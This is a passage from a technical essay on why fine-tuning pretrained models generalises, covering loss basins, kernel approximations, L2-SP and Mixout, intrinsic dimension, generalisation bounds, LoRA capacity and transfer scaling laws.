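A more direct approach is to fine-tune the same checkpoint twice and look at what lies between the results. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, did this with ResNet-50, pre-trained on the ImageNet photographs. They took the final weights of two runs, $w_A$ and $w_B$, and tested the mixtures

$$w_\lambda = (1 - \lambda)\,w_A + \lambda\,w_B$$

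for values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Mixing the weights of two good networks normally produces a bad one. Between the two fine-tuned networks, however, performance generally stayed level all the way across, and some of the mixtures did slightly better than either end. Between two networks trained from scratch there was a clear drop, even when both had started from the *same* random weights.

Neyshabur and colleagues say that the fine-tuned networks share a basin, meaning a region where mixing any two sets of weights gives about the same loss. This differs slightly from the 2010 paper's basin of attraction, but the result still supports the older idea that pre-training determines where a network ends up. It may also help explain why people can merge models with a common base.

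The fine-tuned networks were also closer to each other than networks trained from scratch. Two networks fine-tuned on clip art were 178 units apart in weight space, while two trained on it from scratch were 822 units apart. Each fine-tuned network was roughly 157 units from the pretrained checkpoint. If they had moved in unrelated directions, they would have ended about 222 units apart, so they must have moved partly in the same direction. The difference was much smaller for chest X-rays, which look nothing like ImageNet images. There, the fine-tuned networks were 200 units apart and those trained from scratch were 255 apart. Similarly, *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Deep Representations* (2019) found that networks stay closest to their pretrained weights when the new images resemble the pretraining images.

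In another experiment, they scrambled the new images pixel by pixel, leaving nothing for the pretrained layers to recognise. Fine-tuning was still much faster than training from scratch, so part of the optimisation benefit must come from something cruder than useful visual features.

All of this concerns images. Neyshabur and colleagues caution that transfer between text tasks has a different character.

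### The kernel account

If the weights move only a little, a straight-line approximation might be enough to describe fine-tuning. Write $f(x; w)$ for the score that the model gives to "match" on input $x$. Near the checkpoint,

$$f(x; w) \approx f(x; w_0) + \nabla f(x; w_0) \cdot (w - w_0)$$

Under this approximation, one step of plain gradient descent on a training example $x'$ changes the score of any other input $x$ in proportion to

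$$K(x, x') = \nabla f(x; w_0) \cdot \nabla f(x'; w_0)$$

This quantity, the neural tangent kernel, is large when the scores of the two inputs depend on the same weights in the same way. Training on a pair of sentences about invoices changes the scores of other inputs that the pretrained model handles similarly and hardly affects the rest.

The checkpoint fixes the kernel before fine-tuning starts. The team's data determines only how much each training pair counts, which takes about 3,700 numbers instead of 355 million. That is still enough to fit some noise, but the noise can affect predictions on new inputs only through similarities already in the kernel.

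Malladi and colleagues tested whether language models really behave like this. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a close relative of BERT, on 14 tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label, and set three conditions:

- Predicting with the kernel alone had to reach at least 90% of the performance of fine-tuning.
- The straight-line approximation had to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning.
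- The kernel had to change little during training.

Eight tasks consistently met all three criteria, though the researchers chose the thresholds by hand. With 64 examples per label, the kernel classified film reviews almost as well as fine-tuning did, at 89.2% against 89.7%. It did much worse than fine-tuning at sorting questions by topic, at 77.8% against 93.2%.

The wording of the task mattered a great deal. In these experiments the model filled a blank after the input, such as "It was ___", with a word like "great" or "terrible", much as it had in pre-training. The question-sorting task had only a colon for a prompt. When the researchers used a new output layer instead, as the team does, the kernel fell up to 16 points behind fine-tuning on tasks where the gap had been only 3. Their theory predicts something like this, because it assumes that the pretrained model can nearly do the task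 already. The kernel account therefore explains fine-tuning with prompts better than it explains what the team is doing.

When the kernel at the pretrained weights approximates fine-tuning well, it can replace repeated retraining. *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024) uses it this way to estimate how much each training example contributes to a prediction.

### Making the pull explicit

Ordinary fine-tuning stays near the checkpoint only as a side effect. The penalty on distance from the pretrained weights, which an earlier section mentioned, makes this deliberate. Its usual name is L2-SP, for "starting point", and it adds

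$$\lambda\lVert w - w_0\rVert^2$$

to the loss. On the parabola from earlier, the minimum now lies a fraction $h/(h + 2\lambda)$ of the way from $w_0$ to $w^*$, so the effect is much like that of stopping early, except that the penalty keeps its hold however long training runs. The new output layer gets an ordinary L2 penalty instead.

*Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* compared L2-SP with the ordinary penalty for classifying photographs. On a set of everyday objects, L2-SP raised accuracy from 81.5% to 83.5% with 30 training images per category. With 60 per category the gain was smaller, from 85.3% to 86.4%, as one would expect, since a prior has less influence when there is more data.

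Fine-tuning may not always stay close to the pretrained weights. In the same experiments, a network's accuracy on its original task fell by 24.1 percentage points after ordinary fine-tuning to recognise indoor scenes, compared with 5.3 points when L2-SP was used.

Staying close to the pretrained weights helps only if they suit the new task. *Non-binary deep transfer learning for image classification* (2021) found that L2-SP did worse than the ordinary L2 penalty on datasets chosen to be unlike ImageNet.

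Mixout gets a similar effect by random substitution. At each training step, it picks some of the network's units at random, each with probability $p$, and temporarily puts their outgoing weights back to the pretrained values. (Dropout sets them to zero.) The network has to work with a mixture of old and new weights, which discourages the new ones from straying. Lee and colleagues proved that if the loss curves upwards everywhere with curvature at least $m$, the average loss under Mixout is at least

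$$L(w) + \frac{mp}{2(1 - p)}\lVert w - w_0\rVert^2$$

That is the original loss plus an L2-SP penalty, which grows ninefold as $p$ goes from 0.5 to 0.9. A real network's loss does not curve upwards everywhere, so the proof is only a guide to how real networks behave.

The experiments tested the method on BERT-large, with 20 runs per task. The table gives the mean score, with the best score in brackets. The CoLA task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical.

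| Method | RTE | MRPC | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout and ordinary weight decay | 56.5 (73.6) | 83.4 (90.4) | 38.8 (63.3) |
| L2-SP, weakest setting | 56.3 (71.5) | 86.2 (91.6) | 41.9 (65.6) |
| Mixout, $p = 0.8$ | 64.0 (74.0) | 89.0 (90.7) | 57.9 (63.8) |

Mixout raises average scores a lot but barely improves the best runs, so most of the improvement seems to come from runs that would otherwise have failed. On CoLA, seven of the 20 ordinary fine-tuning runs did no better than chance, compared with one with Mixout at $p = 0.7$. A model stuck at chance has probably not learned the task at all, which is a different problem from overfitting. On SST-2, which has far more training examples, Mixout combined with L2-SP averaged 93.5 and ordinary fine-tuning averaged 93.4.

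Another option is to penalise changes in what the model outputs and leave the weights free. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $\pi_0$ is the reference model's distribution over possible outputs $y$ and $\pi_w$ the new model's, it is

$$D = \sum_y \pi_w(y)\,\log\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

For two possible outputs, the penalty is about 0.37 if fine-tuning moves their probabilities from 50–50 to 90–10, and zero if the probabilities don't change. Developers often use this penalty when they train a language model by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely.

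### Measurements on large models

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* that reinforcement learning leaves most weights unchanged, and that the penalty on outputs has little to do with this. They compared published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, including models of 70 billion weights and more, and counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights were unchanged. The share was 86% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, after more than 8,000 steps. Models trained without the penalty showed much the same pattern.

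After supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from example answers, only 6% to 15% of the weights were unchanged. The team would use this kind of fine-tuning, so most of its model's weights would change too. The model could stay close to the checkpoint only if those changes were small.

Mukherjee and colleagues suspect that the main cause is the training data. In reinforcement learning, a model mostly trains on text it might well have written itself, so it needs little adjustment. Rounding may also contribute. The checkpoints store weights in a 16-bit format where values near 0.02 are about 0.0001 apart, so a much smaller change can be lost. Changes from supervised fine-tuning were still visible in this format, though reinforcement learning often takes smaller steps.

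In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested how far a large model's weights can move before its performance suffers. They added random noise to the weights of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and re-ran standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. Scores stayed virtually the same up to a certain amount of noise and collapsed beyond it. Larger models tolerated more noise. On the safety test for Qwen2.5-7B, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 left the score intact in over 90% of directions, with 99% confidence.

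These plateaus appear when each answer is scored as right or wrong. When Chen and colleagues used tests based on the probabilities the model assigns, the surface was smooth, as it is for small networks. Some of the flatness could arise because a model can become less sure of an answer without changing it. Chen and colleagues argue that this doesn't fully explain the plateaus, because within them the model often rewords its reasoning and still gets the answer right.

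When the researchers searched for the worst direction rather than a random one, even a small move along it ruined every score. Fine-tuning falls somewhere between the two, depending on the data. Along the path to an official fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, which they assume used data similar to the original, safety held up about as well as under random noise. Along the path to a version trained on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, the plateau was narrower. Ten steps of training on harmful requests broke down the model's refusals but left its scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge intact.

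## Few effective parameters: intrinsic dimension and generalisation bounds

Ordinary fine-tuning can change all 355 million weights of the team's model, but the task may need far fewer adjustable numbers. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) taught RoBERTa-Large, a model of the same size, to recognise sentences with the same meaning by training only 207 numbers. The model reached 90% of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning on MRPC, a dataset about as large as the team's.

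A model with so few adjustable numbers is less able to fit chance patterns in the training data. This lets researchers put an upper limit, called a generalisation bound, on its error on new examples.

### Measuring intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest number of adjustable parameters with which a model can learn it to a set standard from a given starting point. Chunyuan Li and others introduced a way to estimate it in 2018, and Aghajanyan and colleagues applied it to pretrained language models:

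1. Freeze the checkpoint's weights, $w_0$.
2. Make a list $z$ of $d$ numbers, all zero to begin with.
3. Choose a random matrix $M$ with one row for every weight in the model and one column for every number in $z$. This matrix never changes.
4. Run the model with the weights $w = w_0 + Mz$, and train only $z$ on the labelled examples.
5. Repeat with different values of $d$, and find the smallest that reaches 90% of the score of ordinary fine-tuning.

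Each number in $z$ moves the weights along one random direction. The new output layer is also part of $w$, so training adjusts exactly $d$ numbers.

For RoBERTa-Large and $d = 1{,}000$, an ordinary random matrix would take up 1.42 terabytes. The researchers therefore used a structured one that a computer can multiply by without storing it in full. The table shows their estimates from a second version of the method, in which each layer also has its own trainable scale and these scales count as part of $d$. QQP has about 363,000 pairs of questions, labelled for whether they mean the same thing.

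| Model | MRPC | QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

Without the scales, RoBERTa-Large needed 322 numbers for MRPC and still 774 for QQP.

The 207 numbers fit in less than a kilobyte, though they are useless without the checkpoint and the random matrix. The 90% threshold is fairly lenient. If ordinary fine-tuning gets 90% of pairs right, the threshold is 81%, which allows nearly twice as many mistakes. But random directions are a crude choice, and Aghajanyan and colleagues think the true intrinsic dimension is probably much lower.

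### Why random directions are enough

In a model with three weights, each possible setting is a point in three-dimensional space. If the settings that solve the task form a flat sheet, almost any straight line through the starting point will hit it, so training one number is enough. If they form a line, a random line will almost certainly miss it but a random plane will hit it, so training needs two numbers. How many numbers need training depends on how many constraints the task places on the weights, which can be far fewer than the number of weights.

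Real networks are more complicated because the good region is curved and has edges. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for the required $d$ under a quadratic loss like the one in the previous section. The required $d$ depends on the curvature in each direction and on where the solution lies relative to the start. Two tasks with the same curvatures and equally distant solutions can therefore need different values of $d$. Missing the optimum along a shallow direction raises the loss only slightly, but the search has to get close to it along the steep ones.

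A good checkpoint could therefore make a task easier by already being right in most of the steep directions.

### Longer pre-training and larger models

To see whether pre-training lowers the intrinsic dimension, Aghajanyan and colleagues trained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch for 200,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 10,000. They then measured $d$ for six tasks at each checkpoint where fine-tuning worked at all. $d$ kept falling as pre-training went on, even though the model was only learning to fill in missing words. Throughout, $d$ was lower for easier tasks, such as judging whether a Yelp review was positive, than for harder ones, such as ANLI, a set of inference questions designed to be hard for language models.

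Checkpoints with a lower $d$ also had higher accuracy on held-out data and a smaller generalisation gap. The theory predicts this, but all the checkpoints came from one run. Longer pre-training could have improved all three measurements without the lower $d$ causing the other two improvements.

Larger models also tended to need fewer numbers. The researchers did not have the resources to pre-train many sizes of the same model, so they compared published ones from eight families, including BERT, RoBERTa and T5. On MRPC, $d$ generally fell as the number of weights rose, even though the models had been made in different ways. Among models of about 100 million weights, RoBERTa's pre-training method gave the lowest values of $d$. Each model had to reach 90% of its own best score, so the required accuracy could differ between models.

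### From a parameter count to a bound

Suppose somebody fixes a model before seeing the $m$ training examples, and that the examples are independent draws from the same source as future ones. (Earlier formulas used $n$ for the number of examples.) Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that the training error is more than $t$ below the true error rate to

$$e^{-2mt^2}$$

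Fine-tuning chooses the model after seeing the examples, so one of the possible models might look good by luck. If there are $N$ possible models, the chance that any of them is off by more than $t$ is at most $N$ times larger. Setting that chance to $\delta$ and solving for $t$ shows that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

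Here "test error" means the expected error rate on new examples. If training adjusts $d$ numbers and each can take $r$ values, then $N = r^d$ and $\ln N = d\ln r$. Aghajanyan and colleagues use a closely related argument and keep only the part that shows how the bound scales:

$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\right)$$

The 355 million frozen weights do not appear in this formula. With the team's 3,700 pairs and the 207 numbers measured on MRPC, $\sqrt{207/3{,}700}$ is about 0.24. Setting $d$ to 355 million instead gives about 310, a bound researchers call vacuous because no error rate can exceed 1.

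The symbol $O$ omits constants, which matter a lot here, so this calculation compares only scales and gives no guarantee about the team's classifier. If each of the 207 numbers takes 32 bits, $\ln r$ is about 22, and the full formula with $\delta = 0.05$ adds 0.79 to the training error. The resulting bound is also vacuous, since guessing between two equally likely answers gives an error of 0.5. If the team could round each number to four bits without losing accuracy, the formula would add only 0.28. Trying 100 values of $d$ and keeping the best would hardly change this, because it adds only $\ln 100$, or about 4.6, to the numerator.

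The team could get a much tighter guarantee by testing the finished model on 1,000 pairs held out of training. This tests only one model, so $N = 1$, and with 95% confidence the true error is at most 3.9 percentage points above the measured error. The bound based on $d$ is more useful for explaining why fine-tuning can work on so little data.

### What the bound assumes

The bound covers only models trained inside the random subspace. In ordinary fine-tuning every weight can move separately, so far more models are possible. Aghajanyan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that ordinary gradient descent stays in such a small space, although they think their experiments point that way. The 207-number result shows that a simple solution exists near the checkpoint, but not that ordinary fine-tuning finds one like it.

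The checkpoint must also not depend on the particular examples in the fine-tuning sample. It can be trained on similar text, which will probably make it more useful. The proof treats $w_0$ as fixed in advance and needing no bits to describe, so $N$ counts only the models reachable from that checkpoint.

As an extreme case, suppose the team's 3,700 pairs and their labels had been in the pre-training corpus, and the checkpoint had memorised them. The model would then get every pair right without further training. With $N = 1$ and zero training error, the formula would put the test error at 2% or less, even if the model could only guess on new pairs. The formula fails here because the checkpoint depends on the examples used to judge it.

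If held-out pairs were in the corpus, the measured test error would be too low for the same reason, and the team would lose the check that might have exposed the problem. Copies without labels also break the assumption, though they probably do less harm.

Contamination of this kind is a bigger risk for public datasets than for a company's private records. Pairs written after the checkpoint's release cannot have been in its corpus, but the team often cannot tell whether older public data was, because many publishers do not disclose what they trained on.

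### PAC-Bayes and distance from the checkpoint

Counting treats every possible model as equally plausible. A PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") instead starts from a prior, as in the Bayesian reading of regularisation, so it can cover fine-tuning of all the weights. In one standard form, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}[R(w)] \le \mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}[\hat R(w)] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(2\sqrt{m}/\delta)}{2m}}$$

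The symbols are as follows:

- $R(w)$ is the error rate on new examples of a model with weights $w$, and $\hat R(w)$ is its error rate on the $m$ training examples.
- $P$ is the prior, a probability distribution over weights that somebody fixes before seeing the training examples.
- $Q$ is the posterior, a distribution over weights chosen after training.
- $\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}$ means the average over weights drawn at random from $Q$.
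- $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $Q$ from $P$. The previous section used it to compare outputs, but here it compares distributions over weights.
- $\delta$ is the chance that the examples are so unrepresentative that the bound fails.

The natural choice for fine-tuning is a prior centred on the checkpoint. *Improved Regularization and Robustness for Fine-tuning in Neural Networks* (2021) uses $P = \mathcal{N}(w_0, \sigma^2 I)$, which means the pretrained weights plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on each one ($I$ is the identity matrix). The posterior $Q = \mathcal{N}(\hat w, \sigma^2 I)$ adds the same noise to the fine-tuned weights $\hat w$. The divergence then becomes

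$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \frac{\lVert \hat w - w_0\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The numerator is the same squared distance that L2-SP penalises, so the further fine-tuning moves the weights, the weaker the guarantee. *Sparse is Enough in Fine-tuning Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2023) uses this framework to explain why pre-training helps. Pre-training moves the prior towards weights that suit language, so the fine-tuned model is closer to this prior than to one based on random weights.

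With realistic numbers, however, the bound is very loose. Suppose the team's model still works with noise of $\sigma = 0.01$, and fine-tuning moves each weight by 0.001. The squared distance is 355, the divergence is about 1.8 million, and the bound adds roughly 15.5 to the training error. For the bound to add only 0.31, each weight could move by no more than 0.00002, which is about one step at the peak learning rate that BERT's makers recommend. More noise would reduce the divergence, but too much would ruin the model and raise the training error. The bound also covers only the average error of many noisy copies, while the team would use the weights without noise.

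*PAC-tuning* (2023) tries to find a better balance by learning a separate noise level for each weight while minimising a bound of this kind. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) avoids the problem by keeping the weights fixed and bounding the error of an optimised prompt.

### LoRA as a limit on capacity

Early work on intrinsic dimension helped inspire LoRA. Like the random-subspace method, LoRA freezes the checkpoint and trains a smaller set of numbers, but it learns its directions instead of drawing them at random, which requires far more numbers. For Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, *How Low Can You Go* (2026) reports about 2.5 million trainable numbers at rank 1 and 81 million at rank 32.

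An adapter of that size does little to stop the team's model from memorising its labels. *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025) cites an estimate that networks can store about two bits per trained weight. At that rate, the 16,384 weights of a rank-8 adapter on a single matrix could store around 33,000 bits, while the team's labels contain at most 3,700. If LoRA does reduce overfitting on a dataset this small, limited capacity is unlikely to be the reason.

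The limit starts to matter with larger datasets. Thinking Machines compared LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. On small and medium datasets of instructions or reasoning examples, LoRA learned as much from each example as full fine-tuning did and reached the same loss. Once a dataset held more information than the adapter could store, LoRA learned more slowly, and low ranks fell behind first.

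LoRA matched full fine-tuning only when its learning rate was about ten times higher than full fine-tuning's and it covered the large feed-forward layers, which hold most of the weights. On Llama-3.1-8B, an adapter confined to the attention layers did worse than one on the feed-forward layers with almost the same number of parameters. LoRA's performance also fell more than full fine-tuning's when training used very large batches, and raising the rank did not help.

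Earlier results were less favourable to LoRA. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on programming and mathematics, using either about 100,000 prompts with answers or about 20 billion tokens of plain text. LoRA learned less of the new material but kept more of the model's earlier abilities. The plain-text result fits the capacity explanation, since billions of tokens can exceed what an adapter stores. Dataset size may explain less of the difference for the prompts, where the choice of layers and learning rate could matter more.

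Reinforcement learning needs much less capacity than supervised training, and Thinking Machines found that even a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning. Each answer earns a single reward, which provides roughly one bit of information, while supervised training can provide about one bit per token. In one experiment, about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each supplied at most 320,000 bits, while the rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B had 3 million parameters.

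Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues took this much further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026). Their method, TinyLoRA, extracts the main directions of each frozen weight matrix, combines them through fixed random matrices and trains only the mixing coefficients. This is close to Aghajanyan's random projection, applied inside LoRA. A Qwen2.5 model trained this way by reinforcement learning scored 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with 13 trained parameters (26 bytes). Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to perform as well.

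Thirteen numbers cannot hold much mathematics, so nearly all of the ability must already have been in the checkpoint. It is harder to tell how the checkpoint acquired it. Thinking Machines chose Llama over Qwen for its main reinforcement-learning tests because Qwen's pre-training data included material that improves its mathematics. This makes the 13-number result weaker evidence about how easily models in general learn to reason, though it does not show that Qwen had seen the GSM8K questions.

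### Bounds that beat guessing

To get a useful bound for a language model, researchers usually compress it and give shorter descriptions a higher prior probability. If the compressed file for a model takes $C$ bits, the term $\ln N$ in the earlier formula becomes approximately

$$C\ln 2 + 2\ln C$$

It makes a big difference whether $C$ includes the whole model or only the changes made to a checkpoint.

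Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, used the second approach to measure the value of pre-training. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (124 million weights) twice, once from the pretrained weights and once from random weights, each time training 30,000 parameters that they projected into LoRA matrices. The table gives upper bounds on the test error.

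| Dataset | From pretrained weights | From random weights |
|---|---|---|
| QQP | 35.27% | 71.72% |
| CoLA | 38.89% | 53.42% |

Both runs had the same number of adjustable parameters, so most of the difference probably comes from training error. Pre-training let the model fit the labels with a small, easily described change. This looks like better optimisation in the terms of the 2010 debate, but it also improves the guarantee for new examples, because the restricted model could not have fitted so many labels by chance.

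Lotfi and colleagues compare these results with the 50% error of random guessing, which is a rather weak baseline. Roughly 70% of CoLA's sentences are grammatical, so always answering "grammatical" gives an error of about 30%, well below the CoLA bound. On QQP, always answering "different" gives an error of about 37%, slightly above the QQP bound. The table is stronger evidence that pre-training helps than that the classifiers perform well.

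The same paper's main results concern pre-training itself. Lotfi and colleagues trained compressed versions of GPT-2 from random weights and derived upper bounds on how often these models would choose the wrong next token in a new document. The best bound was 96.41%, while random guessing would be wrong 99.99% of the time. The compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text.

In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) counted tokens instead of documents as data points, which raised $m$ into the billions or trillions and let them compute bounds for models that write well. For versions of LLaMA2 stored at two bits per weight, the bound on next-token error was 47.50% with 7 billion weights and 58.26% with 70 billion.

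These bounds cover a narrower kind of generalisation. They limit the average error on passages in the dataset if the next token of each were drawn afresh, but they do not cover new passages. They remain valid even though nobody outside Meta knows exactly what LLaMA2 trained on, because $C$ here includes the entire compressed model, and therefore anything it memorised from the dataset. The fine-tuning bounds lack this protection because they leave the checkpoint out of $C$.

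Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the token-level bound and used it to explain why larger models generalise well in pre-training. Their bound adds four terms to the training loss:

$$K\ln V + \Sigma\sqrt{K} + \sqrt{2K} + \text{loss from rounding the weights}$$

$V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, $\Sigma$ measures how much the loss varies from token to token, and $K$ is roughly the model's size in bits, multiplied by $\ln 2$ and divided by the number of training tokens. In a typical case with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, three bits per weight and 20 training tokens per weight, the terms add up to about 1.8, compared with a training loss of about 2 and a loss of about 11 from guessing uniformly at random.

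If developers increase the training data in proportion to the model's size, $K$ stays about the same, but the variation in loss and the damage from rounding shrink. The researchers observed this in Pythia, a family of open models whose training data is public. Their bound applies to slightly altered copies of the models and, like the 2024 bound, only to passages that occur in the data.

The 2026 work closest to the team's situation is *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026), which returns to fine-tuning from a fixed checkpoint. Zhu et al. first trained a model by reinforcement learning with an ordinary LoRA adapter. They then used TinyLoRA to train a second model to imitate the first, and rounded the second model's few trained numbers. The bound depends only on the size of the final update, so the first model's complexity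 does not affect it. The compressed models kept 84% to 97% of the performance of the models they imitated.

Zhu and colleagues could guarantee an accuracy 9% to 51% above the base model's, and within 6% to 11% of what the fine-tuned model achieved, on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The guarantee applies to new prompts from the same source as the training prompts. It does not count the base model's complexity, so it would no longer hold if those training prompts had been in the pre-training corpus.

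## How much labelled data pre-training replaces, and where the benefit ends

One way to measure the value of pre-training is to estimate how much more task data a model would need to perform as well if it started from random weights. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI measured this extra amount, which they called the effective data transferred, for models that learned English text first and Python code afterwards.

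### Effective data transferred

The researchers trained models of many sizes on Python from random weights, with datasets of different sizes, and recorded the loss on held-out code. They then fine-tuned text-trained models of the same sizes on limited amounts of Python. Suppose a fine-tuned model sees $D_F$ characters of Python, and a model trained from scratch would need $D_F + D_T$ characters to reach the same loss. Then $D_T$ is the effective data transferred. When Python was scarce, it followed a simple formula:

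$$D_T = k\,(D_F)^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta}$$

$N$ is the number of weights, leaving out those that represent the vocabulary and word positions. The fitted constants were:

| Pre-training data | $k$ | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half text, half code in other languages | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

For a text-trained model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives a $D_T$ of about 142 million characters, or 475 times the real dataset. (Hernandez and colleagues read about 1,000 times off their plot for the same case, so the formula can be out by a factor of two.)

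Since $\alpha$ is small, ten times as much Python fine-tuning data raises $D_T$ by only about 50%. Making the model ten times larger raises $D_T$ about as much as using a hundred times as much fine-tuning data. Adding other programming languages to the pre-training mix multiplies $D_T$ by 11 when the model is fine-tuned on a single character of Python, and by about 3.5 when it is fine-tuned on a million.

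The paper's best-known calculation, now mostly of historical interest, concerned GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-weight model from 2020. Using the formula, Hernandez and colleagues estimated that if GPT-3 were fine-tuned on one character of Python, its pre-training on text would be equivalent to about 370 million more characters of Python. With 300 characters of examples, the estimate was 2.8 times as large. They suggested this might explain why GPT-3 did better with a few examples in its prompt. They called the explanation speculative because it extrapolated the formula by two orders of magnitude in model size and five in data, and treated examples in a prompt like fine-tuning data.

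English pre-training probably helped the models predict Python mostly through real transfer from English, rather than through Python hidden in the text. Without any fine-tuning, the larger models predicted Python about as well as if they had trained on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text. When the researchers added another 0.3%, the effective data rose 4.5 times. It should only have doubled if hidden Python explained the whole effect.

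The team with 3,700 labelled pairs can't put its own numbers into the formula, because Hernandez and colleagues tested only next-token prediction on Python and said it was unclear whether the result would hold for supervised tasks.

### Later transfer laws

Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, asked how much further pre-training could help. He fine-tuned 15 checkpoints from the pre-training of one Pythia model, with 2.8 billion weights, and fitted the loss as

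$$L = (A\,p^{-\alpha} + G)\,f^{-\beta} + E$$

Here $p$ is the number of pre-training steps, $f$ the amount of fine-tuning data and $E$ the loss that no amount of data can remove. As $p$ grows, the term $A\,p^{-\alpha}$ shrinks towards zero, leaving only the transfer gap $G$ in the brackets. Unlimited pre-training on the same corpus would not reduce $G$, though more fine-tuning data would still reduce the loss.

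Pythia's last checkpoint comes after 143,000 steps. Putting that into the fitted formula gives a rough idea of how much of the bracketed term more pre-training could still remove:

| Fine-tuning data | $G$ | Removable by more pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.166 | 20% |
| Enron emails | 0.595 | 18% |
| Statistics textbook | 1.305 | 7% |
| Invented biographies | 2.570 | 2% |
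| House cat genome | 0.548 | 2% |

The only real way to improve a model's performance on the invented biographies, which describe people in a fictional universe, is to train it on more of them. The cat genome's gap is surprisingly small for data so unlike text. Barnett attributes this to a very high $E$, which means the genome contains little a model can learn. The Enron emails were in Pythia's pre-training data, yet their gap is larger than that of the mathematics papers, which were published too late to be included. The gap is therefore a poor guide to whether a dataset was in a model's pre-training data.

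The exponents in such laws are also easy to misread. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) fitted the 2021 formula to models of heart signals and found that fine-tuning saved data on all six tasks. On the dataset furthest from the pre-training data, the exponent on fine-tuning data was only 0.42, which the paper interprets as limited transfer, whereas Hernandez and colleagues read a *smaller* exponent as a sign that two kinds of data are closer. The exponent describes how fast the benefit grows with more fine-tuning data, but the size of the benefit also depends on $k$, so neither number alone is enough to rank tasks.

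Other researchers have applied the idea to ordinary fine-tuning. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) uses a law with a term for "pre-learned data size", as if the checkpoint had already trained on part of the fine-tuning set. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates how much examples from one subject help with another, and requires that these examples count for less than the same amount of data from the target subject. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) compares training methods by how many examples a reference method would need to match each of them.

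Theory lags behind the measurements. Shabanzadeh and Wu (2026), in *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning*, point out that earlier work on linear models had not explicitly established when transfer makes the error fall at a faster rate than learning from a single dataset.

### When training from scratch catches up

In the Python experiments, pre-training sometimes became a disadvantage once there was enough data. If it only saved data, it would have stopped helping without doing harm. Models with a million weights did better when trained from random weights once they had more than about 100 million characters of Python. The small pretrained models never caught up, even with 10 or 100 times as much data as a model of their size could use. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification, and compared it to a particularly bad starting point that training cannot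 escape. They did not check whether better settings would have fixed it, and thought large models might behave differently.

In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) found a similar crossover in models with 2 billion weights. For each of eight languages, they compared training from scratch with fine-tuning a multilingual checkpoint. Fine-tuning was ahead at first, but training from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. They don't explain why the languages differ, and they note that a different checkpoint would move the crossover. If its pairs average 50 tokens each, the team has about 185,000 tokens, roughly a millionth of the lower figure.

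In computer vision the crossover can come much sooner. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) trained networks to find and outline objects in photographs from COCO, a standard dataset. Networks that started from random weights did as well as those pre-trained on ImageNet, provided they trained for longer, even with only 10% of the training images. He and colleagues concluded that pre-training sped up early training but did not necessarily regularise.

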